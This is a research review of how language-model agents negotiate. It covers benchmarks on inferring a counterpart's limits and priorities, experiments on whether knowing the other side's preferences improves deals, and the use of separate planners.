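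Extra information shouldn't hurt an agent that is free to ignore it, but Zhang and colleagues suggest that friendly messages lead the models to concede too much and that pressure makes their bargaining brittle. Conceding to friendly messages is especially harmful in this test because friendliness is a sign of a conciliatory counterpart, against whom the model should hold firm. A model that concedes in response has detected the cue but chosen the wrong action.

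The researchers repeated the test with 11 of the models, using price histories for 831 Amazon products. This time, each model saw a description of the item and its usual price. The loss from informative messages shrank for all 11 models (from 0.063 to 0.021 for Opus 4.6), but eight still earned less with these messages than without them. The models were probably less swayed by the counterpart's tone because they had a reference price to rely on. Their ranking was similar in both versions of the test, with a correlation of 0.90.

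Most of the models earned less against counterparts whose prices depended mainly on their limit, urgency and stance than against those that reacted strongly to recent moves. Zhang and colleagues see this as the models' failure to use what they could infer. But the two groups of counterparts also set their prices by different rules, so one group may have been harder to bargain with.

### Giving the model the answer

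A model may earn too little because it misjudges its counterpart, or because it judges correctly and then bargains badly. To find out which, Zhang and colleagues ran the same episodes with different amounts of help:

1. No help: the model sees only prices and messages.
2. Exact posterior: in every round, the model also gets a summary of the probabilities that an ideal Bayesian observer would assign. It includes the expected limit with a 90% interval, and the probabilities for urgency and stance.
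3. True type: the model is told the counterpart's actual limit, urgency and stance.

They compared the profits with those of an optimal policy, which they calculated from the program's rules. The gap between that policy and the unaided model splits into three parts:

optimum − no help = (posterior − no help) + (true type − posterior) + (optimum − true type)

If a model earns 20 without help, 21 with the posterior and 28 with the true type, and the optimum is 30, the posterior closes 10% of the gap and the true type another 70%. The remaining 20% is what the model loses even when it knows the truth. These are the results for four models:

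| Model | Closed by the posterior | Closed by the true type | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |

GPT-4o-mini earned barely more when it knew everything about the counterpart, so better inference would help it little. Opus 4.7 also gained almost nothing from being given the posterior over the counterpart's type, but when given the true type it did better than the optimal policy. This was possible because the optimal policy works only from the posterior.

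Without help, Opus 4.7 earned about 73% as much as the optimal policy. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model is held back mainly by uncertainty about its counterpart, but uncertainty alone can't explain the gap, because the optimal policy faces the same uncertainty. The policy's advantages are that it has access to the counterpart's rules and to the full probabilities instead of a summary, and that it can calculate ahead to the last round.

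Opus 4.7 seems able to use the seller's exact limit but not a probability distribution over it. A buyer who knows that the limit is 75 can hold out for a price just above it, but one who knows only that it is probably between 68 and 82 has to weigh a better price against the risk of losing the deal, which is much harder. The model's beliefs didn't improve over ten rounds, so it seems unlikely that the posterior was of little use because the model had already worked out most of it.

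### Mistaking one's own priorities for the other side's

TERMS-Bench involves only a price, so it can't show whether models recognise which issues matter most to a counterpart. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mind or Message*, studied this with 160 negotiations over five issues. The models came from two families and reached a deal 96.2% of the time, but only 0.7% of the deals were Pareto-efficient. Both sides always wanted the same outcome on one issue, yet 76.6% of the deals didn't include it. A random choice among the packages acceptable to both sides would have done about as well on both measures.

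The researchers then gave the finished transcripts to a single model and had it estimate the counterpart's priorities. They varied the information accompanying the transcript but kept the counterpart's offers the same. A random guess at the top priority would be right 20% of the time.

| What the reader was given | Top priority correct |
|---|---|
| The transcript and the negotiator's own priorities | 51.2% |
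| Priorities identical to the counterpart's | 66.6% |
| Priorities opposite to the counterpart's | 51.6% |
| The counterpart's messages in an assertive tone | 52.5% |
| The counterpart's messages in an accommodating tone | 47.2% |
| A note that the counterpart is senior | 52.8% |
| A note that the counterpart is junior | 52.8% |

Changing the reader's own priorities shifted its accuracy by 15 percentage points, even though the evidence about the counterpart stayed the same. The reader was partly assuming that the other side shared its priorities. An employer who did this in the job negotiation would assign its own weights to the other side, as in the fixed-pie assumption. Tone had a much smaller effect, and seniority had no effect on the estimated priorities.

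The reader's estimates of the walk-away value were off by an average of 22.9 points out of 100. This error is surprisingly large because every party's limit was 30% of its maximum, so a negotiator who assumed that the other side's limit was the same as its own would have been right. The reader's confidence did not help identify its mistakes, averaging 0.537 when it got the top priority right and 0.520 when it got the top priority wrong.

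### What a stated belief can show

All these tests rely on the estimate a model reports when asked. An accurate report shows that the model can extract the information from the negotiation, but not that it used the information to choose its offer. In TERMS-Bench, the belief is an optional entry next to the move and has no effect on play. A buyer might report that the seller's limit is 75 but offer 85, either because it ignored its own estimate or to secure a deal. A model may also report a poor estimate and still bargain as if it had a better one.

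To test whether a belief guides a decision, researchers have to change the belief and see whether the decision changes. Giving the model the exact posterior is only a partial test, because it shows whether better probabilities raise profits but not whether the model was previously acting on its own estimates.

The reports in Li and colleagues' study are further removed from any decision. One model answered every question, so at least some of the answers concern negotiations that a different model had conducted. When this model took one negotiator's place and predicted what the other side believed about that negotiator, the prediction matched the other side's reported belief 72.5% of the time, even though that belief was correct only 51.2% of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that the agents follow the conversation better than the preferences behind it. But the same model gave both the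 prediction and the reported belief, so some of the agreement may only show that it interprets the same transcript consistently.

Training can tie a model's moves more closely to its inferences about the counterpart. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) describes a small model trained on examples written by GPT-5.2. Each example contained an explicit inference about the counterpart's preferences, a prediction of its next action, and the move itself. The trained model scored 0.525 in negotiations, compared with 0.495 for one trained on ordinary examples. The improvement may come from knowing the counterpart better, or just from reasoning longer before each move. Training a third model on equally long reasoning about something else would help to distinguish these explanations.

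## Whether knowing the other side's preferences improves the deal

Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Should Know What?* that extra information can't hurt a perfect decision-maker acting alone. It can do harm in a negotiation, because the other side may change its behaviour too. Researchers have tested the value of knowing a counterpart's preferences by telling language models what those preferences are.

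### A car purchase with ten terms

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, researchers at Salesforce had two copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B negotiate the sale of a car. The agents had to settle the price, delivery time, down payment, trade-in value, model, colour, interior, warranty, servicing and accessories. The researchers randomly drew the weights each side gave these terms. An informed agent received a list that sorted the other side's preferences into critical, important and flexible. The list gave the direction of each preference but no numbers.

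They ran 100 negotiations for each of four conditions, scaling utility so that 0 is the walk-away point and 1 is a party's ideal deal:

| Who knows the other side's priorities | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Telling only the seller what the buyer wanted raised the buyer's utility by 0.069 and lowered the seller's by 0.044. The buyer's gain is more than three times its standard error, but the seller's loss is less than twice its own, so it is safer to conclude that the seller didn't benefit from the information than that it was harmed. In a repeat of the test with DeepSeek-R1, the buyer gained 0.070 and the seller lost 0.016.

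The averages appear to cover only talks that ended in a deal. If failed talks count as 0, the buyer no longer gains from facing an informed seller (0.56 compared with 0.57), and the seller's loss grows to 0.074. But the failure rate is noisy. For a later experiment, the researchers reran the condition in which neither side was informed, and only 5% of those talks failed.

Sellers did badly even without the information. When the two sides wanted different options for the model, interior, warranty or servicing, buyers got their choice in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the term. Sellers who conceded on the model or interior did not get a higher price in return. Their prices were within about $1,000 of those in deals where the buyer conceded instead. A list of the buyer's priorities may simply have shown such sellers what else to concede.

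### Beliefs, concessions and gains

To find out where the sellers went wrong, the researchers examined the reasoning that the models write before each message. Another language model extracted what the agent believed its counterpart wanted. A belief counted as correct if it named one of the counterpart's five most important features and the right direction. Informed buyers were right more than 70% of the time by the middle of the talks, and informed sellers improved more slowly. Since their prompts listed the counterpart's preferences, this is little evidence of their ability to infer preferences, but it shows that they hadn't overlooked the list.

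The researchers then calculated two figures for every new offer:

concession = Σ max(0, d × Δ)

own gain = (1/K) × Σ s × Δ

Δ is how far the offer moved on a term, on a scale from 0 to 1. The concession sums over the terms the agent mentioned when reasoning about its counterpart, and *d* is 1 if the agent believes the counterpart wants more of the term and −1 if less. The own gain covers the agent's *K* most important terms, and *s* is 1 if the agent wants more of the term and −1 if it wants less.

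Suppose the employer in the job negotiation moves from (medium, 1, early) to (low, 3, early) after noting that the employee wants remote days. Remote days rise from the bottom of the scale to the top, so the concession is 1. If K is 2, the own gain covers salary and start date. Salary moves half the scale in the employer's favour and the start date does not change, so the own gain is 0.25.

The car agents rarely did this. When they made a concession, their own gain on that turn was usually close to zero or negative. When only one side was informed, that side tended to get the least in return for its concessions. DeepSeek's sellers also conceded without compensation. Its buyers were accommodating, while Qwen's tended to hold back what they thought the seller wanted.

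But a low own gain isn't always a mistake. An employer that opens with its ideal deal (low, 1, early) and then moves to (low, 3, early) has an own gain of 0, because it already has the salary and start date it wants. The move is still excellent, since it lowers the employer's utility by 0.1 and raises the employee's by 0.6. Any agent that opens with its ideal deal will have to make some concessions that look uncompensated. The sellers' final utilities are therefore better evidence of a problem than the turn-by-turn figures.

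### The first price and the trade plan

In 123 negotiations over a sedan, the final price was closely related to the first price proposed and had little to do with how much either side cared about price. The researchers attribute this to anchoring, in which a negotiator adjusts from an initial number instead of working out what a deal is worth. They didn't set the opening prices, so another possible explanation is that some agents were tougher on price throughout. Assigning the first price at random would distinguish between the two explanations.

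The researchers also tried to make the agents trade more deliberately. Before every offer, both agents had to name a feature to concede and one to demand in return, then combine them into a package:

| Condition | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility | Distance from nearest efficient deal | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither informed, no plan | 0.650 | 0.450 | 0.084 | 5% |
| Neither informed, plan | 0.667 | 0.414 | 0.095 | 5% |
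| Both informed, no plan | 0.725 | 0.440 | 0.053 | 13% |
| Both informed, plan | 0.696 | 0.463 | 0.058 | 20% |

Knowing each other's priorities brought the agents' deals closer to efficient, but using the planning template didn't. In one negotiation, the buyer offered a 15% down payment in return for a trade-in allowance of $7,000. The seller responded by offering accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000. Each package makes sense alone, but the seller's took away the higher allowance the buyer had asked for. The template covers one exchange at a time and doesn't require an agent to predict the other side's reply.

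The agents may also have lacked the numbers they needed to plan well. The paper's sample prompt describes even an agent's own preferences only as critical, important or flexible. From these labels, an agent can tell that price matters more than colour, but not whether a lower price would make up for the wrong colour, interior and warranty together.

### Exact values and harder bargaining

Erdogan and colleagues varied how precisely agents know each other's preferences. They tested ten models in three markets, with copies of the same model bargaining against each other. At the lowest level of disclosure, an agent knew only its own values. The middle level added coarse information, such as a ranking, and the highest added exact values. These are some of the results for two of the markets, as a share of the largest possible total gain:

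| Market | Model | Rankings | Exact values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade in two resources | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Trade in two resources | GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Trade in two resources | GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |
| Trade in two resources | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| Auction | GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Auction | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
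| Auction | Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

In the trading market, each agent has several units of one resource and one unit of the other, and prefers the resource it has less of. Suppose A has three apples and one orange, while B has one apple and three oranges. A values an apple at 45 and an orange at 55. B values an apple at 95 and an orange at 5.

| Trade | A's gain | B's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
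| A gives three apples for three oranges | 30 | 270 | 300 |
| A gives one apple for three oranges | 120 | 80 | 200 |

If A knows only that B prefers apples, it knows that swapping equal numbers will help both sides. Swapping all three happens to produce the largest total. A can't tell from B's preference alone whether B would accept one apple for three oranges. With exact values, it can see that B would still gain 80.

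If B proposes the equal swap and A replies with the one-for-three trade, A has made what Erdogan and colleagues call an extractive counteroffer, which raises the gain of the side making it but lowers the other side's gain and the total. In markets where B had more opportunity to make such counteroffers, exact values raised GPT-6 Sol's average number of them per negotiation from 0.63 to 1.50. B's gain rose by 11.1 percentage points of the maximum total, while A's fell by 22.5.

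Extractive counteroffers don't always lower the total. GPT-6 Luna also made more of them when it had exact values, yet its total gains rose. Luna and Sonnet 5 had missed more than a quarter of the possible gains when they had only rankings, so they had much more room to improve. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.1 were already close to the maximum, so any large change in their totals had to be a decrease.

When the agents bargained over a single price, knowing exact values could lead to more deals but less equal ones. In talks of up to six messages, Grok 4.7's agreement rate rose from 80% to 100%, but its average score for how evenly deals divided the gains fell from 0.89 to 0.17, on a scale from 0 (one side took everything) to 1 (an equal split). Its sellers took 98.7% of the gains when they moved first and 17.4% when the buyer did. Longer talks made the division more equal for several other models, including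 GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5.

The auctions had three buyers and three sellers, each of whom submitted one price without seeing the others. The rules paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. A pair traded at the midpoint if the bid was at least as high as the asking price.

Suppose a buyer values an item at 80 and the seller's cost is 40. If they submit prices of 70 and 50, they trade at 60 and gain 20 each. But a buyer that knows the seller's cost might bid 45, and a seller that knows the buyer's value might ask for 75. They then fail to trade and lose the combined gain of 40. Knowing the other side's exact values led sellers to ask for more in all ten models and buyers to bid less in nine. The submitted prices still matched buyers and sellers in pairs that could have produced over 99% of the possible gains, but many of those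 pairs didn't trade because the buyer bid less than the seller asked.

All the models ran at low reasoning effort, and more reasoning might have prevented some of these failures. The confidence intervals account for variation between markets, but not for variation between repeated runs of a model in the same market.

### Whether the two studies conflict

The car sellers didn't use their knowledge to their own advantage, but many of the agents in the later study did, at the expense of the total. These findings are compatible, partly because the car study compared no information with a ranked list, while the results in the table above compare rankings with exact values.

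Both studies also found that information can help when there are many terms to trade. When both car agents were informed, their deals were closer to efficient. Erdogan and colleagues repeated their trading test with ten resources, where swapping everything each side had in abundance achieved at most 72% of the possible gain. Giving the models exact values instead of rankings raised the total for nine of the ten models and hardly changed it for GPT-6 Sol. GPT-5.1, which had done worse with exact values when there were two resources, rose from 63.8% to 80.4%.

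Results conflict on what happens when only one side is informed. In price bargaining, Erdogan and colleagues compared giving the seller alone exact values with telling both sides only that a profitable price existed. When the seller made the only offer, having exact values raised its gain for all ten models. When the buyer made the only offer, informed sellers did no better, or did worse, in nine of the ten, probably because they could only accept or refuse. In auctions with four models, the side with exact values took a larger share of the gains in every case. The car seller could make many offers but gained nothing.

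The precision of the information may explain part of the difference. The informed car agents had instructions to give the other side "JUST ENOUGH to accept", but their list of priorities didn't include that amount. In TERMS-Bench, Claude Opus 4.7 similarly gained almost nothing from probabilities but a great deal from the counterpart's actual limit. Precision can't explain the whole difference, though, because when Miceli-Barone and colleagues gave one side both exact price limits, the uninformed side still took the larger share.

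The benefit of knowing the other side's preferences probably also depends on the number of terms. When price is the only term, a seller that knows a buyer will pay 80 can ask for 79. A car seller negotiating ten terms still has to search through combinations of them for a good offer, even if it knows the buyer's priorities.

The instructions were also very different. The car agents' prompt included the line "Making a deal is important!" and a later instruction to converge. Erdogan and colleagues told their trading agents that immediate agreement and equal gains were not objectives, and gave them a procedure for calculating the value of each possible trade. The car agents' instructions gave them more reason to use their knowledge of the other side's preferences to please it.

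Finally, the car study used older models. Researchers could test these explanations by running the car purchase with a newer model and changing one thing at a time, first replacing the list with exact weights and limits, then using neutral instructions.

Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) reports on another comparison of five leading models. This is probably the study by Bergemann and colleagues, which has the same number of negotiations and models. Price limits in that study were private, so it doesn't measure how much knowing the other side's limit helps.

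### What an agent knows about its own side

In both experiments, the researchers told each agent what its own side wanted, but an agent acting for a real person has to find this out. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Agents based on Claude then traded the books on their behalf.

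Each participant also ranked ten books. The agent put a pair of books in the same order as its person 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. The agents traded well, but the market still fell short, mainly because they lacked information about the people they represented.

Better opponent modelling wouldn't correct an agent's mistakes about its own side's preferences. Suppose the employee's agent wrongly believes that the employee's weights are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. It will value (low, 3, early) at 0.1 and refuse it in favour of the middle settlement, which it values at 0.5. The employee would actually get 0.6 from the first deal and 0.5 from the second. An employer that studied the agent's offers could accurately infer what the agent was trying to get and still not know what the employee wanted.

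Anthropic also reran the trading many times with different models and instructions, and found that the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. The car sellers' prompt may therefore not be the cause of their results, although the book trading was a different task with different instructions.

### Rankings, exact values and a separate planner

A market operator can choose how much the agents learn about each other. For a simple exchange, knowing how the other side ranks the items may be enough to find the best trade, and exact values can make the agents bargain harder over the gains. With ten resources, the agents needed the exact values. Conversation can supply some of this information. When Erdogan and colleagues extended trading talks from two messages to twelve, GPT-5.1's gains rose by 30.6 percentage points if the agents knew only their own values,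 but by 2.8 points if they had exact values from the start.

Informing both sides may increase the total gains but leave one party worse off. In a price negotiation limited to one offer and one reply, GPT-5.1 sellers who moved first took 97.3% of the gains when both sides knew the exact values, up from 68.8% when they knew only that a deal was possible. A person whose agent moves second in such a negotiation has reason to want the agent to keep their limit private. In the auctions, giving everyone exact values also lowered the total for nine of the ten models, so giving rankings instead would be better for most of them.

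Another option is to give the exact values to a separate planner. Erdogan and colleagues had a third copy of the model propose a trade that would maximise the total, which each agent could privately accept or reject. With exact values, the planner came close to the maximum for all four models tested. With less information, the agents did better by talking to each other directly. The planner differed from the agents in both its goal and its information, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two explains the results. The planner also received the true values, whereas in practice the parties would have to report their own and might exaggerate to get a better trade.

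An agent can also have a separate planner, as CICERO did. The agents in the negotiating competition similarly use a program to choose each offer. Perfect knowledge of the other side's preferences raised their average utility against all eight test opponents. In the job negotiation, such a program could check all 27 deals, and a language model would only have to write the message.

The Salesforce researchers recommend an explicit search over sequences of offers, but neither they nor Erdogan and colleagues tested a planner acting for one side. A good test would give two car sellers the same information about the buyer and let only one use a search program. If that seller did much better, the main weakness would be in choosing offers.

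A planner of this kind would also be better at finding extractive offers. If the employee's reservation value were low enough, the employer's planner would replace (low, 3, early) with (low, 2, early), raising the employer's utility by 0.05 and lowering the employee's by 0.3.
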